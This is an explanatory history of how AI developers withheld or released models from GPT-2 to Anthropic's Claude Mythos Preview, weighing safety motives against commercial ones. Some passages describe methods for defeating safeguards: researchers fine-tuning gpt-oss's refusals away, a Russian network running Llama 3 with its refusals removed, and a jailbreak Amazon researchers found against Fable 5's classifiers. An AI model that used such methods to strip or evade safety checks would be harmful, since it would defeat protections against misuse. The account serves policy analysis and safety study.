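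The commercial explanation fits the events equally well. In July 2019, midway through the staged release of GPT-2, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In its announcement of the deal, quoted by TechTalks, OpenAI said that its research required a lot of capital. It wrote that the most obvious way to raise the money was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it intended to license some of its technology instead. Within a year it had a product, and a few months later it also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft.

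OpenAI gave up no obvious income when it published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, but if it had published GPT-3, other companies could have sold access to the same model, perhaps more cheaply. Hugh Zhang and the EFF had warned in February 2019 that companies might cite safety to justify closing work they wanted to keep for commercial reasons. Their warning fits GPT-3 better than GPT-2, because OpenAI now had a commercial reason to keep the model closed and acknowledged it.

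OpenAI withheld all eight versions of GPT-3, including the smallest, which is the best evidence that worry about misuse was not its only reason. Several were no larger than the full GPT-2, which OpenAI had judged safe enough to publish. They had trained on more text and were probably somewhat better than GPT-2 models of the same size, but that hardly makes a version with 125 million parameters dangerous. Researchers could have used them to study how the model's behaviour changed with size, though OpenAI may have thought that few people wanted them.

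To separate safety motives from commercial ones, one has to look for decisions in which safety cost the developer money. OpenAI's review is a partial example, because it turned away some potential customers and made others limit their products. But a new company also has commercial reasons to avoid scandals, and most businesses would test an expensive service on a few users first. The long waiting list is equally ambiguous, because it limited both misuse and server load.

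Google did not publish its chatbot Meena in January 2020 or sell access to it. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, told Cottier that "ethical concerns were the single most important reason" for withholding language models there, including LaMDA, a chatbot Google described in a paper in January 2022. Turc knew this could sound like public relations, but thought the managers were genuinely worried about the models falling into the wrong hands. Google was also reluctant to use text generators in its own products.

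A company that neither publishes a model nor makes money from it shows better evidence of caution than one that keeps the weights and charges for access. In Google's case the evidence is not conclusive, because the company had a very profitable search business to protect and an offensive chatbot could have embarrassed it.

OpenAI probably had both motives, and nothing it has published shows how much each one mattered. It did not have to choose between them in 2020, but it would have to if keeping a model private stopped being profitable or selling access to it became dangerous. OpenAI had announced no rule for either case. It did not say what evidence would persuade it to publish the weights of GPT-3, whereas the staged release had at least been heading towards publication.

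### What other developers copied

According to The Decoder's 2026 retrospective *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the gradual release of larger and larger models never caught on, and developers turned to safety measures they could put in place before launch. An API made some of those measures possible, and other companies adopted it fairly quickly. Cottier found that AI21 Labs in Israel and Inspur in China both followed OpenAI's approach with their own large models in 2021.

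Neither company needed to share OpenAI's fears to do so. AI21 mainly said it wanted to speed up AI development and give more people access to it, and anyone who signed up could use its model free at the entry level. It sold access to language models, so publishing the weights of its best one would have made little commercial sense. In 2019 it had limited its public demonstration of HAIM to the size of models others had already released, but by 2021 it could offer the public its largest model without releasing the weights.

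Cottier compared what the developers of nine models similar to GPT-3 had published. He knew of none whose weights outsiders could obtain before open copies began to appear in May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper. Five of the nine developers also kept their training code private, but nearly all of them described how their models worked and which settings they had used in training. Cottier thought they did this partly because researchers expect it and partly because credible results attract talented employees.

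The published settings gave imitators some help. Connor Leahy had to guess several of these settings when he tried to rebuild GPT-2, and he partly blamed the guesswork for his poor result. Cottier estimated that knowing all of them would save about 8% of the computing needed to replicate GPT-3, or roughly $440,000, though he thought the figure could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. Developers were therefore sharing information that helped their rivals while withholding the finished model, which would mainly have helped people who could not afford to train one.

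Holding back a paper demands more restraint, because the developer also delays the credit for its work. Cottier estimated that DeepMind could have published its paper on Gopher, a large language model it announced in December 2021, nine months earlier. He thought that developers delayed both this paper and, before it, the GPT-3 paper partly to understand the possible harms before such models became widely available, and that the two delays had probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly. If he is right, some of the most effective caution of these years was hardly visible from outside, and other developers could not have followed the example until the delays had ended.

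Google published the weights of Switch Transformer, another large model, in January 2021, but withheld those of several others. Cottier found that the reasons Google, DeepMind and OpenAI gave for withholding models included preventing misuse and protecting commercial property. In December 2022 he estimated a 70% chance that the three companies would, on average, become more closed in each following year. He expected the commercial incentives to withhold models to strengthen as the models became more capable and more expensive to train.

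## Openly published models overtake withheld ones, 2021 to 2025

For more than two years after OpenAI described GPT-3, the public could not download a model of its size. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, but withholding them came to matter much less because volunteers, academics and other companies published models of their own. OpenAI itself resumed publishing model weights in August 2025.

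| Date | Model | What the developer held back | What ended the restriction | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 to February 2022 | EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B | Nothing, except for one week with GPT-NeoX-20B | The week ran out | Research |
| Spring 2022 | OpenAI's DALL·E 2 | The weights, and access for people on a waiting list | OpenAI dropped the list five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out, but kept the weights | A paid service, with safety as the reason for going slowly |
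| May 2022 | Meta's OPT-175B | The weights, except from approved researchers | BLOOM offered the same size in July | Research and reputation |
| July 2022 | BigScience's BLOOM | Nothing, though the licence forbids some uses | No restriction on access | Research |
| August 2022 | Stability AI's Stable Diffusion | The weights, except from about 1,000 researchers | A leak and a planned release, within two weeks | Reputation |
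| February 2023 | Meta's LLaMA | The weights, except from approved researchers | A leak, about a week later | Research and reputation |
| July 2023 | Meta's Llama 2 | One of four sizes | Meta did not publish that size | Weakening rivals that sell access |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | The training data | No restriction on the weights | Reputation |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Both sizes, during extra safety tests | The test results | Competing with other open-weight models |

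### EleutherAI rebuilds GPT-3

EleutherAI, which InfoQ (2021) described as a grassroots collective of volunteers, started on the chat service Discord in the summer of 2020 to rebuild GPT-3. One of its founders, Connor Leahy, had decided a year earlier not to publish his copy of GPT-2. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) recalled that it began with computing time that Google had been giving Leahy since his GPT-2 project.

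Stella Biderman, one of the group's leaders, later told the US Senate that the founders thought withholding GPT-3 was stifling research into what such models could do and how biased they were. According to the group's own history, its members had not expected to get very far, but it was the height of a pandemic and they had nothing better to do.

In January 2021 CoreWeave, a company that rents out processors, offered the volunteers at EleutherAI enough of them to train a model as large as GPT-3. EleutherAI paid nothing, but promised to thank CoreWeave prominently, to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and to publish the weights. EleutherAI told its members that CoreWeave liked open source and the idea of "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". Microsoft had licensed GPT-3 a few months before, so CoreWeave had a commercial interest in a free alternative.

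EleutherAI published GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, in March 2021. It had held the models for months because it was preoccupied with the many problems in its code and did not expect much interest in such small models. GPT-J followed in June with 6 billion parameters and did about as well as a GPT-3 version of similar size that OpenAI sold. GPT-NeoX-20B came out in February 2022. EleutherAI (2022) announced it a week before anyone could download the weights, as a thank-you to the companies that had donated computing. This was a timed release of the kind the Partnership on AI had described, except that it was meant to benefit sponsors.

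None of these models matched the largest version of GPT-3, which averaged 54.0% on seven language tests, compared with 49.3% for GPT-NeoX-20B. But anyone with two high-end graphics cards could run GPT-NeoX-20B at home, and people with much more computing power could fine-tune it.

### The argument for publishing

EleutherAI's essay *Why Release a Large Language Model?* explained the group's policy. Researchers need a model's weights to study its inner workings, and some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 had existed for some time without causing a catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size could not end the world. It thought researchers should study them before more dangerous ones arrived. It also argued that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 by publishing the paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. Anyone with enough money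 could then build one, and EleutherAI expected a tiny minority of dangerous actors to do nearly all the harm. It called the alarm over language models "security theatre" that let companies look responsible by charging for access, while cheap troll farms carried on as before.

The essay gives no calculation for its 99% figure, and its argument assumes that the most dangerous people can afford to train their own model. That assumption is reasonable for governments but not for petty fraudsters. The group did set a limit, saying it would not publish a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what it might do. That is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and the group does not say in the essay at what size between the two it would become cautious.

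Leahy had also come to accept a familiar excuse for releasing models. He told VentureBeat that convincing machine-made text would keep getting cheaper whether or not his group released one. The same was true in 2019, but he withheld his GPT-2 copy then because he decided that setting a good example mattered more.

In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) found it curious that people who thought large models too dangerous to release were still happy to use them. Those positions are more consistent than they suggest, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off an abusive customer. They made a better case for releasing models by listing published studies that had depended on earlier open ones, including a study of how much of its training text a model memorises.

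Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI's volunteers would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner, and Meta would have finished OPT-175B only two weeks sooner. Meta's shorter delay supports EleutherAI's claim that withholding did little to stop well-funded groups.

Jack Clark had left OpenAI by the time GPT-J appeared. Clark (2021), in *The scaling will continue until performance saturates*, expected more and more developers to follow different release strategies. He did not agree with all of EleutherAI's arguments but was glad it had written them down. Google, by contrast, was providing some of the computing without saying why, and Clark wondered whether it wanted such models to spread across the internet. Google had also paid for the two student copies of GPT-2.

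### OPT-175B and BLOOM

On 3 May 2022 Meta announced OPT, a family of models built to match GPT-3 in size and performance. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote in *OPT* that Meta would publish the versions with up to 66 billion parameters and give the largest, with 175 billion, to researchers who applied. The Grover team had released its models in much the same way in 2019. Meta did not pause to study one size before publishing the next, although the 66-billion-parameter version came a little later than the others.

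Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) presented the release as part of the company's commitment to open science. The licence prohibited commercial use, partly to prevent misuse. OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 did. Zhang and colleagues had not tried to correct this, because they wanted a faithful replication, and they considered the technology premature for commercial products.

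"OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models" also cited the Partnership on AI's 2021 recommendations, but as a reason for disclosing more. Along with the code, Meta published the team's logbook, a daily record of what went wrong in training. Hardware failures alone forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months. Papers usually leave out such details, so imitators could learn from the logbook what they would otherwise have had to learn from their own failures.

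By 26 July more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for OPT-175B. Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022) reported that the company had approved 668, in 49 countries, after checking each request by hand. Meta gave priority to applicants who had published papers and had an institutional email address. The process favoured established researchers, but it gave far more of them access than OpenAI's four partnerships had in 2019.

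On 12 July, ten weeks after OPT appeared, a project called BigScience published BLOOM, a model of similar size with 176 billion parameters. More than 1,000 researchers had worked on it, and Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) valued the French public grant for its computing at €3 million. The project aimed to give universities and small companies a kind of model that only a few industrial laboratories had. Anyone who accepted the licence could download BLOOM, including people whom Meta had turned down or not yet answered.

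BLOOM's licence contains 13 restrictions on how people may use the model. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the project, describes this as a compromise between unrestricted access and responsible use. The terms also cover fine-tuned versions and models trained on BLOOM's output. A licence with legal force was stricter than the approach of OpenAI and Salesforce, which in 2019 had only asked people to behave responsibly. But BigScience could not see what people did on their own machines, and a licence is less likely to deter a propagandist than a company with a legal department.

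### DALL·E 2's waiting list

A company can control how people use its API, but it cannot stop them from going elsewhere. OpenAI found this out with DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In spring 2022 it gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. On 18 May it promised to add up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). On 20 July it began to sell credits for extra pictures and to invite a million people (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022), which would have taken about 19 years at the rate announced in May.

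In August the start-up Stability AI gave a similar program, Stable Diffusion, to just over 1,000 researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) pointed out that Stable Diffusion lacked the filters that stopped DALL·E 2 from making pictures of public figures. The weights leaked, and on 22 August Stability AI published them. Willison noted that people could run the program on their own computers and use it commercially, under a licence that forbade uses such as generating false information.

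Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* quotes a collaborator who called the project "100% open. 100% free." Openness also helped the company commercially. It ran its own online version, and in October it raised $101 million from investors who had hardly heard of it a few months earlier.

OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL·E on 28 September, 37 days after Stable Diffusion came out. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company credited what it had learned from users, which had helped it improve its filters and misuse detection, and did not mention competitors. Other people did mention them, including a commenter called johnfn, who thought DALL·E had "missed the boat" and is quoted in *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022).

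The timing suggests that competition hurried OpenAI, but doesn't prove it. Most of the expansion had begun in July, before Stable Diffusion was public, and the filters may really have improved. Either way, the waiting list no longer protected anyone from fake pictures, since people who wanted to make them could use a program without filters.

### LLaMA and Llama 2

Meta tried gated release once more with LLaMA, which it announced on 24 February 2023 in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan.

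Each person given access to a gated model increases the risk of a leak. The formula for the chance that at least one of several independent developers publishes a model also gives the chance that at least one recipient leaks it. If each of the 668 recipients of OPT-175B had a 0.5% chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one would leak it was about 96%.

LLaMA was also much more tempting to copy than OPT-175B, which was of little use without a lot of expensive hardware. Meta's researchers reported that the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests, and within days of the leak hobbyists had compressed the smaller versions enough to run on a laptop. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk of releasing the model.

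On 18 July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for anyone who accepted its licence, which this time allowed commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed special permission, which affected only a handful of Meta's largest competitors. Meta held back a version with 34 billion parameters because it had not had time to test it thoroughly for harmful output. It published a larger version with 70 billion parameters the same day, so it had not judged models of that size too dangerous to release.

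Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the commercial reasoning in an open letter a year later. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing them did not undercut its revenue as it would for companies that kept their models closed. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology. Meta may have been sincere about open science too, but its incentives had become almost the opposite of OpenAI's, because it made its money from advertising and could afford to give away what OpenAI was trying to sell.

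### DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of this reasoning from customers, partly so that competitors could not train on it. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which did about as well as o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming and showed its reasoning in full. The licence allowed almost any use, including training other models on R1's answers, but DeepSeek did not release its training data.

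The public waited four months this time, compared with more than two years for a downloadable model of GPT-3's size. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that keeping a technology closed gave a company only a temporary advantage, and that publishing earned respect and attracted talented people. DeepSeek also competed with OpenAI on price by selling access to its models very cheaply.

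Eleven days after the release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed.

### OpenAI publishes weights again

At the end of March 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2. In June he delayed it until later in the summer. In July he postponed it again, without a date, to allow more safety tests, saying that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. On 5 August OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. It said it wanted people to build on open models made in the United States, at a time when the best open models were Chinese.

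During the delay, OpenAI tested what a skilled attacker could do with the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that other developers usually reported how often their open models refused dangerous requests. Those refusal rates describe only the released version, and attackers can fine-tune the refusals away. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the refusals away themselves, which they called malicious fine-tuning.

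They imagined an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They began by rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in two fields:

- In biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialised questions. Some of these used laboratory instructions into which another OpenAI model, o3, had deliberately inserted mistakes.
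- In cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

Under rules OpenAI set before the test, a model is "High" risk in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so the researchers used o3 as their main comparison.

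| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory instructions | Worse, and below human experts | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Long questions about creating biological threats | Worse, though above human experts | No clear difference |
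| Four tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Professional hacking exercises | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | Both failed every task without hints | Not compared |

The fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in hacking. The original model had refused the long questions about biological threats and scored zero, so removing the refusals alone made a large difference. It had always attempted the hacking exercises but failed them for more general reasons, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising ideas, and training on a few hundred more exercises did not fix these problems. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve three-quarters of them.

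OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add only a little to what people could already do in biology with open models, and this contributed to the company's decision to publish it. The comparison probably overstates the addition, because they fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models. But a determined attacker might get further than they did, since they had limited data and fairly simple tools, and did not try putting back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the training text.

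### One check instead of four steps

OpenAI published a weak version of GPT-2 and watched what people did with it before considering a stronger one. For gpt-oss, in 2025, it did its research first, including tests of the altered model that an attacker would use, and then published both sizes on the same day. This let it learn without first releasing something it could not take back. OpenAI also had a written threshold by then, whereas in 2019 it had never said what finding would stop the next release, although the final decision on gpt-oss also depended on other considerations.

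A check before release covers only the harms that the testers think of, while a staged release might also reveal unexpected uses by the public. OpenAI's 2019 list of harms, for example, did not include cheap filler text published for money.

The comparison with other open models has the same weakness as OpenAI's final decision about GPT-2, which rested largely on how little the new version added. Wallace and colleagues recognized that many small additions by different developers could together reach a dangerous level, and they recommended judging absolute risk as well.

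### What became of the harms forecast in 2019

Clark looked back on the GPT-2 decision in his newsletter in June 2024. He thought the feared misuses had mostly arrived, but later and with less effect than OpenAI had expected. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes his more general lesson that people who understand a technology may foresee its uses correctly but have a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity. That is a problem if they use the forecast to justify restrictions now.

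Clark had supported regulating the training of large models early on, but by 2024 he was warier of it. He wanted people to be extremely cautious about granting governments any powers, because governments rarely give them up. He still stood by OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments systematically monitor how AI spreads and what it does to society. Such monitoring would have been useful whether or not GPT-2 turned out to be dangerous.

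There is now at least one documented case of each misuse that OpenAI listed in February 2019.

| Misuse forecast in 2019 | Later example | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | A Russian-linked news site, from September 2023 | GPT-3, through OpenAI's service |
| Impersonating others online | Iranian operators posing as journalists, reported in October 2026 | ChatGPT |
| Abusive or faked social media posts | Comments by the same Iranian operators | ChatGPT |
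| Spam and phishing | WormGPT, a tool on sale to fraudsters by July 2023 | Reportedly GPT-J, as downloaded weights |

The news site gives the best evidence of what a text generator adds to propaganda. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after it began to use AI. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI therefore helped the propagandists mainly by saving labour. The Cornell surveys of 2019 could not detect this benefit because they measured how credible one article was.

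OpenAI's report of October 2026 describes campaigns that used AI as one tool among several. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), Russian operators set up a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, and a few of the resulting stories spread widely enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media attracted little notice. The parts that worked best needed an institution or byline that people would trust, which fluent text generation alone cannot provide.

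The phishing case tests EleutherAI's argument most directly. The security company SlashNext reported in July 2023 that WormGPT, which wrote convincing business emails for fraudsters, was apparently built on GPT-J. Its customers could hardly have trained a model themselves. It is unclear how much money they made with it. Wallace and colleagues cite reports of criminals using hosted models for phishing too.

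Most of the political examples involve models on a company's own servers, partly because companies can see what happens there. OpenAI can read a propagandist's requests to ChatGPT, but nobody can do the same for a copy of Llama on a private machine. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that a Russian network with ties to the news site in the table had switched to running versions of Llama 3 itself, with the refusals removed, so OpenAI could no longer ban its accounts.

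## Claude Mythos Preview and the models withheld in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, and two of them, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had signed the GPT-2 announcement seven years earlier. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* called Mythos Preview the first major language model since GPT-2 whose developer had delayed general release for fear of disrupting society. This overlooks Google, which had kept its chatbots private partly over safety, but no developer since 2019 had argued so publicly for withholding a model.

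### What Anthropic withheld, and on what evidence

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and the company offered up to $100 million in free usage. Participants used the model through Anthropic's API or large cloud services and did not download the weights.

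Anthropic published far more evidence than OpenAI had in February 2019. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Outside contractors checked 198 of the model's reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

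The model could also exploit flaws. It produced working attack programs for known flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Understanding AI noted that the test covered only one of Firefox's layers of defence, and that most of the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had since repaired.

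Finding flaws and writing attack programs with the model required very little skill or money. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an attack program in the evening and had a working one the next morning. A thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. A general release could therefore have given working attack programs to many people who could not write their own.

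Outsiders still had to take most of the evidence on trust. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. They published cryptographic hashes of some findings and promised to reveal the underlying documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the software's maintainers. The Partnership on AI had once suggested that researchers who postponed a paper use hashes in the same way.

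Anthropic did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to release models of similar ability eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output. It intended to try those safeguards first on a less capable model. Unlike OpenAI when it withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019, Anthropic set a condition for release, but it did not say how well the safeguards had to work.

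Anthropic also had self-interested reasons to wait. Understanding AI noted that Anthropic was short of computing power and that the model was expensive to run, priced at five times as much as Opus 4.6. Keeping the model from competitors could also protect Anthropic's lead. Its safety policy provided for delaying a model with significant capabilities that no other company had released, until Anthropic had a strong argument for going ahead or lost the lead. Its restraint therefore depended partly on what its rivals did. Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz", but he expected that the caution was justified this time.

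### Whether the danger was real

AISLE, a start-up whose own AI system finds and repairs software flaws, challenged the announcement within days. Its researchers took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, isolated the relevant code, and asked small, cheap models what was wrong with it. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. A flaw in OpenBSD was harder, and only the larger version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had published the previous August, worked out the whole problem. Fort concluded that much of this ability was already widely available, and that the system built around a model mattered more than the model.

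The small models had a much easier task than Mythos Preview because AISLE had already found the right piece of code for them. Fort acknowledged this and said the experiments did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves. The first tests on the FreeBSD flaw also did not include repaired code. After a reader tried repaired code, AISLE ran six models three times each on both the original and the repaired code. Every model found the flaw in the original every time, but in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, the models reported a flaw that was no longer there.

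Most code in a large program is sound, so a model with that many false alarms would give its users a great many useless reports. The 2019 detectors of GPT-2 text had the same problem on websites where people had written nearly all the articles. Fort thought a good surrounding system could filter out the model's mistakes, which is plausible, but his experiment did not test it.

AISLE's experiment also did not test whether the models could build working attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (May 2026) that Anthropic had been most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. But the April announcement had emphasised the number of flaws found at least as much, so the sceptics had reason to concentrate on that.

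*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, considers the two abilities separately. Its index combines about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model builds attacks. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI explained that people who had found the two models about equal had often relied on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on tests that both models had nearly mastered.

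In its review, Epoch AI was less sure that the model had made a large practical difference to finding flaws. Serious recorded flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's credits had also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better there than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. It still concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that releasing them widely would force developers to repair flaws much faster.

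In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute found that the model was a step up from earlier models, at a time when models were already improving rapidly. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview took over one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

Opinion remained divided. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes an early user saying the model found more than its predecessor with less detailed instructions. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, told people who found his video about the model alarmist that he was "50/50" on whether people had exaggerated its abilities. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he also set out the case against the view that they had.

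If cheap public models can recognise such flaws, as AISLE's finding suggests, withholding a better model protects less than it seems to. But attackers can use the cheap models too, which makes it more urgent for defenders to find and repair the flaws first.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic opened this class of model to the public on 9 June, 63 days after the first announcement. It released one underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards lifted.

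Fable 5's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI programs that check what users ask for. If a request concerned hacking, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to train a rival model on Fable's answers, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that the classifiers sometimes caught harmless requests. Outside testers, who were offered rewards, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole range of forbidden behaviour. The AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought nobody could rule such techniques out completely, so it also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to look for misuse.

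Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Fortune that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to list its shares just over a week earlier. The planned listing gave Anthropic an obvious interest in selling its best product.

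Anthropic ended the restriction because it trusted its safeguards, and maintainers had not necessarily repaired every flaw that Mythos Preview had found. For a flaw reported on 7 April, Anthropic's 135-day limit for publishing the details would have run until 20 August. Any unrepaired flaws matter little if the safeguards are as good as the tests suggest, but they will matter again if somebody breaks the safeguards.

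Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases. It supported letting the government block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

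The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised to let government testers examine important future models and their safeguards before release. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and discover. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could produce the same results.

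### Mythos Preview and GPT-2 compared

By some measures, rivals quickly caught up with Mythos Preview. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in mid-May that in outside tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI had introduced that model 30 days after Anthropic's announcement. But Epoch AI's index, which includes harder tests, put the ordinary GPT-5.5 clearly behind Mythos Preview.

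| | GPT-2 in 2019 | Mythos Preview in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | A list of four imagined misuses | Thousands of real flaws, most of them undisclosed, and working attack programs |
| Who could use the full model | Four named research partners, and a few journalists in demonstrations | Eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| What defenders could do with the time | Study how convincing and detectable its text was | Find and repair flaws in their own software |
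| How soon others matched it | A student team published a near-equivalent after 189 days | After 30 days by some tests, but not by Epoch AI's index |
| What ended the restriction | Little sign of misuse, similar models elsewhere, and a wish to finish the demonstration | New safeguards, after 63 days |
| What the public received | The weights | Access to a successor with safeguards, but no weights |

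Anthropic had demonstrated what its model could do, whereas OpenAI had mostly forecast what GPT-2 could do. But part of Anthropic's case was also a forecast. The model had found flaws in a laboratory, but the wave of attacks that the company feared would also have depended on how many criminals used the model and how fast defenders reacted.

The GPT-2 and Mythos Preview cases differ most in what defenders could do with the delay. Mythos Preview threatened software, and each flaw that the partners patched during the nine weeks stayed fixed, even if a rival released an equally capable model the next day. Defenders had no comparable way to protect readers from fake news written with GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues expected models like Mythos Preview to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, and wanted the limited release to give defenders a head start.

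Anthropic could also withdraw a model after releasing it. It shut down Fable 5 on the day the government's order arrived, whereas OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 after publishing the full model in November 2019.

### Whether OpenAI and Google followed

The Decoder ended its comparison of the two cases by suggesting that OpenAI's next release would show whether Anthropic's restraint would become a norm. On the day of the Mythos announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model and planned to give it only to a small group of companies through its existing Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI therefore did not get the idea of restricting such models from Project Glasswing.

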